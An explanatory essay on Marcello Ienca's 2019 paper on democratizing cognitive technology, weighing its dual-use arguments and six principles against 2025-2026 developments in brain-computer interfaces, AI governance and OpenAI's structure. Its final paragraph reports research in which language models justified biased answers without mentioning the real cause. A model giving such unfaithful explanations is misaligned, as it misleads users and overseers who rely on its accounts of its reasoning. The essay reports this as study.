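# Marcello Ienca's "Democratizing cognitive technology: a proactive approach" (2019): its argument, its six principles and his later governance proposals

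## What the paper means by cognitive technology and why its misuse worried Ienca

Marcello Ienca is an ethicist who studies artificial intelligence (AI) and devices that connect to the human brain. In *Democratizing cognitive technology: a proactive approach*, Ienca (2018) argued that societies should give people fair access to both kinds of technology and make decisions about them democratically, starting while the technologies are still easy to change. In this fourteen-page work of normative ethics, he sets out what governments, companies and researchers ought to do, drawing his facts from other people's studies.

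The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the article online on 19 June 2018 and in an issue on 1 December 2019, so citations give either year. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) uses 2019. When the article came out, Ienca held posts at ETH Zurich and at the University of Basel, where he completed a doctorate in biomedical ethics in 2018. TUM appointed him to its professorship for the Ethics of AI and Neuroscience in 2023, according to the biography for his talk *The Hybrid Mind*. He calls his proposal "preliminary" several times, and in the paper's last sentence he leaves a "comprehensive ethical, legal and political framework" to future research.

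### A definition by function

Ienca uses "cognitive technology" to mean technology that assists, enhances or simulates cognition, such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning and deciding. The educational psychologist John Sweller used the term in 1989 for techniques that help people learn and solve problems. Computer scientists later extended it to software and devices, and by the 2010s IBM was promoting its AI business with the phrase "cognitive era".

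Ienca divides cognitive technology into two branches. The first, neurotechnology, connects to the nervous system to monitor, assist or change its function. It includes brain stimulators, neural prostheses and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which record brain signals and turn them into commands or information for a computer. The second branch, AI systems, simulates some part of intelligence. His examples include virtual assistants, question-answering programs and robots.

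The branches affect the mind in different ways. A brain stimulator acts on neurons to change processing inside the head, while a digital assistant does some processing outside the head and the person uses the results. Ienca takes this distinction between internal and external processing from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, but says only that each branch "mostly" works in its own way. He also reports an argument that would weaken the distinction further. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that an external aid can count as part of a person's mind when it does the job a brain process would otherwise do. On that view, a reminder app that a person with dementia relies on differs from a memory implant mainly in being outside the head.

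Ienca defines cognitive technology by what it does for human thinking, whatever the hardware or software, so his argument does not depend on Clark and Chalmers being right. He infers that the ethics of a technology should also depend on its effect on cognition, which means that an implant and an app that do the same thing to someone's thinking should be discussed together. In 2018 they were mostly discussed separately. Neuroethicists examined brain devices, computer ethicists examined AI, and the two groups had only begun to share conference programmes.

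Ienca's definition is loose, though. He first counts anything that assists, enhances or simulates cognition, but then says that the two branches qualify when someone uses them to influence, assist or augment *human* cognitive capacities. An autonomous weapon that picks its own targets meets the first definition because it simulates a decision, but arguably not the second, because it augments nobody's thinking. Yet such weapons are among the uses that trouble him. Technologies that share a function can also differ in risk. *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), a conference report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says that neurotechnologies carry the known risks of AI and their other components, and add new ones because the devices draw on the nervous system directly and can expose mental and emotional states. One framework can cover the known risks, but the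 new ones may require rules that a chatbot wouldn't need.

Ienca's better reason for treating the branches together is that engineers were already combining them. Most BCIs of the time relied on machine learning. Brain recordings are noisy and vary from person to person, so engineers collect samples while a user performs known tasks, train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) on them, and use it to interpret new signals.

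By 2026 the AI component could do far more. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that had paralysed him and severely slurred his speech. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right. It did less well in everyday use, where he rated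 53% of sentences as completely correct straight away and 92% as at least mostly correct, including sentences he fixed himself.

It is difficult to say how much of such a sentence comes from the brain and how much from the language model. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, decoded recordings from a participant with ALS without any external language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. Their system and measure both differ from those of Card and colleagues, so the results can't be compared directly, but text with nearly one wrong character in four is hard to read. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) review the field in *From Neurons to Conversation* and warn that fluent output may go beyond what the neural signal supports. A sentence produced with a language model's help combines internal and external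 processing, so a rule written for only one of Ienca's branches would miss part of what produced it. UNIDIR points out that brain recordings, in turn, give AI developers new data. Ienca made this convergence of neurotechnology and AI one of his six principles.

### Dual use and the evidence for it

Dual use is the possibility that people will use technology built for a beneficial purpose in harmful or military ways. Ienca presents it as a conflict between the duty to help people and the duty to prevent harm. Researchers who are free to develop a brain implant can help patients, but someone may use the same technology to cause harm. If a government restricts the research to prevent that harm, it also delays the benefit to patients. Ienca's historical examples include military uses of civilian research and civilian uses of military research. Wartime codebreakers used Alan Turing's early work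 on computability, and the ARPANET, a forerunner of the civilian internet, began with contracts from the US Department of Defense.

On neurotechnology, Ienca relies on a 2012 review by Michael Tennison and Jonathan Moreno, who paid special attention to projects funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). They found three categories with military or security uses: brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), technologies to enhance soldiers, and systems for detecting deception and assisting interrogation. Ienca describes one DARPA programme, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, which aimed to detect the brain's subconscious response to danger and turn it into a warning the soldier could act on. His source is DARPA's 2007 call for proposals, which shows only what the agency wanted. Much of the paper's military material likewise concerns aims rather than results. Ienca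 concedes that nobody was using deception detection technology in official security operations, and his article, which appeared in June 2018, still lists a computerized exoskeleton for soldiers as due by the end of 2017.

The firmest evidence comes from a 2012 experiment, which bears more on crime than on war. Ivan Martinovic and colleagues tested whether BCI headsets already on sale could leak their wearers' secrets. They showed volunteers images on a screen and searched the brain recordings for signs of recognition, which gave them clues to PIN codes, banks, months of birth and home locations. The recordings made the attackers' guesses better than chance but did not identify the answers with certainty, so Ienca overstates the result when he writes that such attacks "reveal" this information. The experiment still shows that a cheap consumer device can leak information its wearer never chose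 to share. Ienca had less evidence about implants, chiefly an analysis by Laurie Pycroft and colleagues of how an attacker might seize control of a deep brain stimulator and interfere with a patient's movements or emotions.

### Military neurotechnology in 2025 and 2026

Most military neurotechnology is still in the laboratory. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for UNIDIR, describe it as "in its very early stages" and still cite Tennison and Moreno's three categories. They consider controlling drones and other uncrewed vehicles through a BCI to be among the most probable uses, and commanders remotely controlling soldiers' behaviour to be among the more speculative.

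Speakers at UNIDIR's conference in November 2025 described a similar situation. UNIDIR summarises the work as laboratory research, experimentation and limited testing, and expects the first realistic applications in rehabilitation, recruitment and training, where conditions are easier to control than on a battlefield. If armed forces adopt the devices for operations, special forces will probably use them first. In *The Brain as a Battlefield*, Rickli, Knappe and colleagues (2026) judge that defence applications are at an even earlier stage than civilian ones, which they think gives governments a "window of opportunity" to set rules.

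However, armed forces now have more civilian products to borrow. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reported on a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and a start-up called Neurable are studying whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. A $500 consumer headset already uses Neurable's technology to suggest a break when the wearer's attention flags. According to the full article in Marine Corps Times, the researchers will compare brain recordings with performance under strain, such as memory with and without sleep deprivation. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the US National Defense University, speaking for himself, warned that enforced use of such devices could become a basis for controlling behaviour. Neurable's co-founder Adam Molnar answered that the feedback is meant to inform users and that the company does not enforce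 "neurological conformity".

Ienca was concerned about both systems for enhancing soldiers and military use of consumer devices. The soldier-enhancing systems he described from DARPA's plans are still mostly plans, but militaries are adopting ordinary consumer devices on a small scale, much as his definition of dual use would suggest.

### The political background

Ienca worried about who might get hold of these technologies at least as much as about the devices themselves, and he names three developments. First, governments had built systems of mass surveillance. China had reportedly installed more than 20 million cameras, Russia's security service could search internet traffic without first showing telecom companies any paperwork on its targets, and Edward Snowden had disclosed secret documents of the US National Security Agency. Second, cyberattacks were growing. One in October 2016 hit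 Twitter, PayPal and Spotify through a central node of US internet traffic, and hackers also intervened in that year's presidential election. (Ienca writes that they broke into a candidate's email server, but the emails that became public came from the Democratic National Committee and from the account of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman.) Third, he saw Western democracy "shrinking" with the rise of nationalism and authoritarian populism.

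These episodes involved cameras, phone records and stolen passwords, not brain devices. Ienca argues by analogy that because states and criminals used the last generation of information technology against individual freedom and free elections, they may do the same with a generation that works on thinking itself. The analogy is reasonable for AI, which was already helping to sort surveillance data when he wrote. For neurotechnology, it is a forecast that depends on many people coming to wear or carry the devices.

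Ienca gives populism only one sentence and two citations, but the point matters more to his argument than this suggests because it adds elected Western governments to the list of possible misusers, alongside criminals and foreign intelligence services. Anyone who shares that fear has a reason to distrust strict state control. Ienca distrusts it too, but he does not want to leave matters to the market either.

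### The companion paper in *Neuron*

Five months earlier, Ienca had addressed a narrower version of the question with Fabrice Jotterand and Bernice Elger. *From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse* (Ienca, Jotterand and Elger, 2018), published in *Neuron* on 17 January, discussed only neurotechnology and how neuroscientists should respond to its dual use. The three rejected an outright ban on military neurotechnology, and a University of Basel press statement, *From Healthcare to Warfare* (2018), gives two of their reasons. A ban could delay treatments for people with Alzheimer's disease or spinal injuries when ageing populations need more of them. It could also drive military experiments underground.

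The first reason depends on how much research the two uses share, and for speech implants they share a good deal. The Marine Corps Times reports that the US Defense Department is putting $2.3 million into clinical trials of BrainGate, and the man whom Card and colleagues describe is a participant in a BrainGate trial. A ban on all military funding would affect patients like him, but a ban on interrogation devices alone would harm patients much less, so the argument from delay hardly applies to it. The second reason applies to any prohibition on weapons, yet states still banned chemical weapons and set up inspections.

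Ienca and colleagues proposed a neurosecurity framework instead of a ban, combining calibrated regulation, ethical guidelines, and efforts to raise awareness among scientists. According to the Basel statement, the guidelines would include a code of conduct for military research, and the rules should protect people's "mental privacy and integrity". In the June paper, Ienca cites this work and again favors a middle course, asking for "a calibrated combination of technological freedom and risk-management strategies". He extends this approach to AI and gives users of the technology a part in decisions that the *Neuron* framework had left mainly to regulators and scientists.

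## The case for democratization over free markets or strict regulation

Ienca rejects both laissez-faire and strict regulation and argues for a middle course between them. He takes this range of policies from a 2006 workshop at Arizona State University, whose participants thought that cognitive enhancement technologies could destabilise individuals and groups. The laissez-faire approach leaves decisions to producers and users and relies on markets to filter out harmful products. Under the strict regulatory approach, the state restricts the technology, often because supporters of this approach believe that nobody should use technology to push human thinking past its natural limits.

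Few of the people Ienca mentions hold either position. For laissez-faire, he cites neurotechnology companies that want less oversight from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and investors who complained in 2012 that the agency was slow to approve new devices. But someone can want faster approval without wanting to abolish it. For strict regulation, he cites the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but that ban would cover only one use of AI.

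The workshop's white paper, *Policy Implications of Technologies for Cognitive Enhancement* by Daniel Sarewitz and Thomas Karas (2007), also described two positions between the extremes, managed optimism and managed scepticism. Ienca doesn't discuss them. Even if both extremes are wrong, he needs a further reason to prefer a democratic policy to other moderate ones, such as ordinary safety regulation by an expert agency.

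### What he means by democratization

Ienca defines democratization as group decision-making about a technology in which all participants can get fair access to it and count as equals at various stages. For cognitive technology, those stages include design, development and application.

He bases this on the work of the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose entry on democracy in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2006) describes it very generally as group decision-making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. Ienca wants equality at several stages, and he adds fair access to the thing under discussion, which is not part of Christiano's idea. For example, citizens can vote as equals on whether to build a nuclear power station without getting access to a reactor.

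He refers to "participants" in his general definition, but when he applies it to cognitive technology, he promises access and equality to "users". Someone questioned by police with a brain scanner or attacked by an autonomous weapon isn't a user in any ordinary sense. Much of his concern about dual use is for such people, so the definition would serve his purpose better if it covered everyone a technology affects.

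### Why markets are not enough

Ienca gives three reasons for not leaving cognitive technology to the market: novelty, magnitude and timing. All three draw on the computer ethicist James Moor, who argued in 2005 that new technologies create "policy vacuums", where no rule covers what people can now do, and "conceptual muddles", where it is unclear which existing idea applies.

Novelty is the least durable of the three, because legislators can pass the missing laws. They have partly done so for consumer neurotechnology. In the European Union, medical devices must pass clinical trials and an outside assessment, while a consumer headset faces much lighter product-safety rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why EU Policy Must Catch Up to the Neurotechnology Boom*. A headband that claims to improve concentration could plausibly belong in either category. The EU has since classified devices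 that stimulate the brain through the skull as medical devices, even if the maker claims no health benefit. Headsets that only record brain activity remain easier to sell. Novelty is as much a problem for regulators as for markets, since officials who don't yet understand a device can write bad rules for it.

Ienca uses "magnitude" to mean that these technologies could change how people think and therefore how societies develop. He quotes a US Air Force officer who predicted that BCIs could transform military dominance as nuclear weapons had. He admits that this potential was "still largely unexpressed" in 2018, when neurotechnology gave only slight access to the brain and people could still tell AI from a human in many tasks.

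That admission is out of date for AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at once, then say which was human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

BCIs have advanced much less. In November 2026 the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, released *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They found that no BCI on sale had been shown to reliably take users beyond normal human capability in real-world conditions, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026). The researchers interviewed nine scientists and company employees and held a workshop in Brussels. The experts expected the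 first real enhancement to be in controlling external devices and the next to be in decoding speech from outside the skull, but the report gives no dates. The implant that Card and colleagues describe restores speech to a paralysed man, which is a great benefit to him but doesn't take him beyond what healthy people can do.

That finding weakens the magnitude argument for BCIs, but there is still a case for oversight, because a technology can do harm well before it makes anyone superhuman. Organisations are already trying out BCIs to monitor fatigue in aviation and mining, and Nexithon Technologies argues that the pressing problems are in these workplaces, where a worker may feel unable to refuse a supposedly optional headband. The workplace example also supplies a step that Ienca leaves out. A large effect doesn't by itself show that markets will handle a technology badly, since markets distribute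 many important goods well. They do badly when the buyer benefits and someone else is harmed, as when an employer buys the headset and the employee loses privacy.

### Timing and the Collingridge dilemma

Timing is the most important of the three reasons because it explains why Ienca wants action now. He argues that a technology is easiest to change while it is new. Under laissez-faire, society would wait to act until cognitive technology was in wide use, when it would be harder to change.

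This is only part of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology's effects are hard to predict because they appear only after people use it widely. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions depend on the technology and changing it is hard. Ienca uses only the difficulty of late change in the June paper. He sets out the whole dilemma in *Dual use in the 21st century*, an article written with his ETH Zurich colleague Effy Vayena and published later that year. Ienca and Vayena (2018) concede that it is hard to weigh risks against benefits before the research is done.

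That prediction is difficult counts against acting early. If concepts are as muddled as Ienca says, a government that locks in rules now may choose the wrong ones. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and Ienca and Vayena likewise ask for governance that is "adaptive" as well as proactive.

Better monitoring would also help. Tu (2026) reviewed studies of implanted BCIs in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* and found that they were small, sometimes counted the same patients twice, and had incomplete long-term follow-up. Tu proposes collecting a common set of safety data for every patient, from before the operation until the device is no longer in use. This would let regulators learn while there are still few users.

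Ienca's argument from timing now applies differently to his two branches. AI assistants are already in mass use, so it is too late to settle the rules before adoption. Yet developers retrain and replace their models every few months, and a regulator can still require changes to the next version. The habits, jobs and software that people have built around the assistants will be much harder to change. For AI, then, the timing argument is strongest for uses that have not yet spread.

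Neurotechnology is closer to the position Ienca described. Implants are only beginning to move from short laboratory sessions into long-term and home use, as Tu notes. Consumer devices are further along. Tech Policy Press reports that, according to an analysis of nearly 300 firms, 60% of companies that work only on neurotechnology now make consumer products. Mass adoption still lies ahead, though. In *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026), the Open Knowledge Foundation expects millions of people to acquire such devices "in the coming years" and warns that marketing claims far exceed what the products can do. California has already acted. From January 2027 it will bar employers from using AI-enabled workplace tools to collect workers' neural data, with exceptions for safety and for some defence and aerospace work.

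The timing argument, however, supports early action of any kind, including a ban on a weapon that no army has yet deployed, so it doesn't favour democratization in particular. The June paper has "proactive" in its title, but in it Ienca explicitly argues against laissez-faire and strict regulation. The explicit contrast between reactive and proactive governance comes from his article with Vayena, where being proactive means anticipating misuse and paying for prevention. Their example is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which started with $460 million from three governments and two charities to prepare for epidemics.

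### What strict regulation might cost

Ienca argues that strict regulation can destroy benefits and concentrate power. He sees the potential benefits as enormous, citing a group of AI researchers who wrote that the eradication of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". Hopes or fears on that scale could justify almost any degree of freedom or restriction for developers. His argument is more convincing for particular products, such as a speech implant that a slow approval process would keep from patients.

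Ienca worries that top-down control could give a small political or economic group power over the technology, especially where the government is undemocratic or flawed. He takes an example from Moor: in the early years of computing, US authorities debated whether to create a central government database of all citizens and decided against it. Ienca thinks the database would have led to a very different World Wide Web, with top-down services and less privacy.

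The story doesn't quite fit the argument, because building a database is a government project, and a government could build one while regulating computers very little. Moor's episode is probably the proposed National Data Center, which members of Congress attacked on privacy grounds at hearings in 1966 and which the government never built. The supposed effect on the Web is also speculative, since Tim Berners-Lee invented it at a European physics laboratory more than twenty years later. And the decision didn't stop intelligence agencies from collecting data on a vast scale, as Ienca himself shows in his account of the Snowden disclosures. The episode does support the case for public debate, because elected representatives openly objected to, and stopped, a plan that would have concentrated power.

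The proposed ban on autonomous weapons is a harder case for him. Ienca reports that more than 1,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for it because they feared an arms race, and he places it at the strict end of his range without saying outright that he opposes it. Neither of his two objections applies to it very well. Surgeons and warehouses could still use robots, and the ban would take a power away from governments. A better objection is that autonomy depends largely on software, which inspectors can't count as they count missiles, so states that cheated could gain an advantage over those that complied.

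States have not agreed to a ban on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But some of the countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, AFP reported in The New Indian Express (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft them, and the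 states left open whether they will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat (2026) in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

A ban on one use of a technology hardly fits Ienca's range from free markets to strict regulation, since it is strict about that use and permissive about everything else. *The Limits of Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology the same summer as his paper, argues for something close to such a ban. It argues that "dual use" is too crude an idea for neuroscience, because the line between civilian and military work has blurred and governments disagree about which uses count as misuse. It says regulators should identify specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military.

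One of their examples is chemicals that incapacitate people by acting on the central nervous system. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts law enforcement from its ban on toxic chemicals, so police may be able to use agents that are forbidden to soldiers. In 2002 Russian forces used a fentanyl-based agent to end a hostage crisis in a theatre, and it killed many of the hostages. In 2015, twenty countries argued that the exemption should not cover such agents. In this example, a democratic state might misuse the technology inside its own borders, and the remedy is to narrow the exemption, which requires neither a free market nor a general ban.

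### Wider access and more misusers

If fair access is part of democratization, more people will be able to misuse the technology. Ienca and Vayena say so themselves. Among the trends that they expect to shape dual use, they list a "proliferation of actors", which they attribute partly to open access and the democratization of science. Other things being equal, they write, this raises the probability that people with bad intentions will get hold of dangerous knowledge. (Ienca's June paper mentions a related worry, Nick Bostrom's, that openness could intensify a race to build advanced AI.)

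Suppose each person with access to a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to do serious harm, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one person does so is about 0.1% among 1,000 people and about 63% among a million. How much this matters depends on how much damage one person can do. A thief with a BCI headset might steal a few PIN codes, but somebody with an enhanced pathogen might start a pandemic. Medical implants fall between the two. Ienca and Vayena describe a 2017 FDA warning that an attacker could drain or reprogram a range of pacemaker models used by more than 450,000 patients.

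Wider access also means that more people look for weaknesses. Ienca and Vayena point to ethical hackers, who break into systems so that the makers can fix the flaws before criminals find them. This works best where repairs are quick and cheap. A company can send a software update to every headset it has sold, but nobody can recall a virus after its release. The case for broad access is therefore strongest for tools that let one user do only limited, repairable harm, and Ienca's single rule for all cognitive technology is too general.

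Ienca and Vayena respond to proliferation by proposing that research institutions, national funding agencies and international bodies share oversight, rather than by calling for less access. They argue that the threats are now too varied for a single authority to control. Funders could require every applicant to explain how someone might misuse the research, as several British funders already do, and each scientific field could write rules for its own risks.

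This would miss people who work outside institutions, such as the "biohackers" Ienca and Vayena discuss, who experiment in home laboratories and sometimes on themselves. In Germany, anyone who practises genetic engineering outside a licensed facility risks a €50,000 fine or up to three years in prison. Ienca and Vayena think this law might improve security but could also end citizen science. They suggest instead a free public registry in which independent researchers would have to describe their projects and the possible risks. The police could fine anyone who owned certain equipment without an entry.

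Ienca and Vayena acknowledge that a registry would not eliminate malicious researchers, who have good reason not to sign up, but they hope it would make honest researchers easier to distinguish from malicious ones. This is plausible for biology, because a home laboratory needs recognisable equipment such as a machine for copying DNA. It would work badly for cognitive technology. Millions of people may soon own a brain-recording headset, and almost everybody owns a computer that can run AI software, so the police could infer very little from possession. A public description of a project's risks could also give malicious readers ideas. And the scheme depends on a state that can make registration compulsory and impose fines, so it is less decentralised than it looks. Ienca and Vayena leave legal enforcement to later work.

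### Access to a technology and a say in decisions about it

The misuse objection applies to access. Letting more people vote on how a society uses brain implants doesn't give anyone an implant or the means to attack one. Ienca's definition of democratization combines access and participation in decisions, which are easier to assess separately.

In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues found that people use "democratising AI" to refer to four goals: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits, and giving more people influence over its governance. These goals can conflict, and Seger and colleagues warn against treating democratization as another word for accessibility. A company that lets anyone download its model widens access, but it may have done so without consulting the public, who might have asked it to wait. Seger and colleagues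 give governance the main role because people need a legitimate way to settle conflicts among the other goals.

On this view, Ienca's best argument is for giving the public a say in decisions about cognitive technology. His fear of concentrated power is a reason to make governments and companies answer to the public, whether or not everyone can own the technology. Fair access would then be one of the questions the public decides, and the answer may differ between a memory aid and an interrogation device.

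In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy and duplicates existing institutions. It also takes resources, which creates injustices of its own. For example, someone with two jobs has less time for a consultation on algorithms than a retired engineer does. He also thinks that a participating public would have moral blind spots, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. He would prefer to make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic.

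Himmelreich's criticism applies closely to Ienca, because Ienca asks for equality among users during design, development and application. The charge of duplication is fair for implants, since medical regulators already examine them and answer to elected governments. It is weaker for consumer headsets, which get little oversight. But that lack of oversight is at least as good a reason to give a regulator the power to act as it is to hold a vote on every product. Ienca also doesn't explain why users should be equals at every stage when the public could set the limits and leave the engineering to engineers.

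Democratization is also hard to treat as an alternative to laissez-faire and strict regulation, because those are policies and democratization is largely a procedure for choosing one. Citizens deciding as equals could choose either. If they voted to ban a brain implant, the decision would meet Ienca's demand for equality in decision-making but violate his demand for fair access, and he doesn't say which should take priority.

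## The six principles and what became of their examples

Ienca gives practical advice on democratization in six principles: avoidance of centralized control, openness, transparency, inclusiveness, user-centeredness and convergence. He says they summarize common positions in writing about computing and democracy, and he offers them to researchers, funding agencies and regulators. He illustrates them mostly with projects that were under way when he wrote. Some of these projects have since changed a great deal, and their later history is a fair test of the principles.

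### Avoidance of centralized control

Ienca thinks it morally better if no company, government or other organised group accumulates unrestricted power over cognitive technology. He fears that the number of actors will shrink, as happened on the Web when a few companies such as Google and Facebook came to drive most of the traffic. He also fears that governments will be able to watch citizens far more closely than citizens can watch governments.

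Ienca proposes a counterpart to antitrust law. Regulators would stop anyone from restricting access to cognitive technology or its development, from design and coding to manufacturing, so that small groups and individuals could enter the field. This addresses the first risk much better than the second. A competition authority can block a merger between two headset makers, but it can't stop a ministry from reading citizens' brain recordings. That takes courts, warrants and freedom-of-information laws, which Ienca doesn't discuss.

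Ienca recommends decentralized development and cites Wikipedia and the Linux operating system as successes. Both still thrive. But Linux also runs on the servers of Google and Facebook, so decentralized development of a tool doesn't stop power from concentrating among the companies that use it. His example from cognitive technology is Nervousnet, a platform for pooling data from networks of sensors, which never became nearly as widely used as the other two.

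No single company dominates neurotechnology yet. About 48% of the companies identified in the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy* are in North America and 38% in Europe, though data on China is lacking. But the number of companies may be the wrong measure of centralization. In July 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation (2026) held an online summit on the "brain commons", about how openness could help align neurotechnology with human rights. Reinhold Scherer of the BCI Society said there that power lies with whoever controls the algorithms and platforms that interpret neural data. If he is right, a market in which fifty headset brands all send their recordings to one company's model would be very centralized.

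### Openness

By openness, Ienca mainly means that everyone can get and share the design of a cognitive technology or its components. Research results should also be free to read and use. He also uses the word to mean building cognitive technology into every application and device, so that no small group can monopolise it. He quotes Elon Musk's argument that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have an "AI superpower".

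Microsoft's programming interfaces, one of his examples, show how much the two senses differ. A developer's program can send Microsoft a photograph, for example, and get back a description of its contents. Anyone can build on such a service, but Microsoft controls the design and can change the terms. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop inferring emotions from faces and would make customers apply for face recognition. Both changes probably protected the people in the photographs, but Microsoft alone decided on them. When thousands of applications depend on one company's service, AI becomes widespread while control over it becomes more centralized.

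OpenAI has changed more than any of his other examples. Ienca described it as a nonprofit sponsored by Microsoft, and quoted its aim of distributing the benefits of AI "as widely and evenly" as possible. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised again in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. At the time of the reorganisation, the Foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

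So a nonprofit still has formal control. However, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the company's board, with a second due to step down from it within a year, so most of them would be supervising themselves. Other charities have raised concerns about the Foundation's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). A tax filing valued the Foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which it gave about $41 million in grants, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Comparing the grants with the stake is a little unfair, since the nonprofit had only about $14 million at the start of that year.

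In June 2026 OpenAI submitted a confidential filing to sell shares to the public, but it had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued at the same time that AI should be broadly distributed and that a handful of companies or governments should not control it (Business Today, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*). Ienca would agree with the sentiment, but a company can distribute a service widely and still keep all the control over it.

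OpenAI keeps private the weights of its leading models, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two open-weight models under a licence that lets people use, modify and sell them. They were its first since GPT-2 in 2019, and the company had postponed them over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The larger one runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Open weights give people real access, but not the blueprint Ienca had in mind, because rebuilding a model requires its training data and methods. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones.

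Ienca concedes that openness has a downside. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argued that sharing code and science could make a race to build advanced AI closer. A developer a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to three months, it would lose the race by running the same tests, so it has a reason to skip them. Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good in the long term too.

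Ienca responds only that further research should find the right degree of openness. Bostrom's distinction is more useful because it lets developers publish their safety methods while holding back what would mainly help a rival catch up. The objection has also become more pressing, because open-weight models are only months behind, so a leading developer can't pause for long without losing its advantage.

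OpenBCI, which Joel Murphy and Conor Russomanno founded in 2013, has stayed closer to Ienca's description. It offers open-source kits for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. At the brain commons summit, Zoe Steine-Hanson of OpenBCI and Christoph Guger of the device maker g.tec both favoured making some layers of a device more open than others, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation. Open hardware and software help researchers and hobbyists, but manufacturers keep some firmware and medical devices closed for safety, partly because of rules on electromagnetic interference.

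Brain recordings are the most difficult layer because pooled recordings could help doctors predict dementia, but insurers could use the same recordings to profile customers. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for laws based on how people use the data, so that basic research can continue. That seems better than a general rule of openness, provided someone can check what companies do with the recordings they hold.

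Panellists at the summit also cited TCP/IP, the open protocols that carry internet traffic, as proof that businesses can flourish on open infrastructure. They can, but Google and Facebook came to dominate that traffic, so openness doesn't guarantee that Ienca's first principle is met.

### Transparency

Transparency means enabling the public to understand the internal processes of cognitive technology. Ienca has in mind artificial neural networks, which learn from data without leaving reasoning that a person can easily follow. People who can't follow a system's reasoning can't notice when it is biased or tell whether to trust it. He also hopes that schools will teach students to use these systems competently.

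Ienca praises the ethics principles that IBM published in 2017, which called for clarity about when and why a company applies AI, what data, expertise and training methods it uses, and who owns the data. These disclosures are useful, but they don't meet Ienca's own definition, because a customer could read all of them and still not know why the system gave a particular answer. IBM issued a revised set of principles in 2018 and has since dropped the "cognitive" branding.

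The Automatic Statistician does meet it. This research software looks for trends in a dataset by trying combinations of simple patterns, such as a steady rise or a yearly cycle. It keeps a combination that fits well without being needlessly complicated, then writes a report describing each pattern. The report is a faithful explanation because each part of it describes part of the model.

In 2026 somebody with a spreadsheet is more likely to ask a language model, which can write an equally clear explanation without that guarantee. A reasonable-sounding explanation can make an opaque system seem transparent. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

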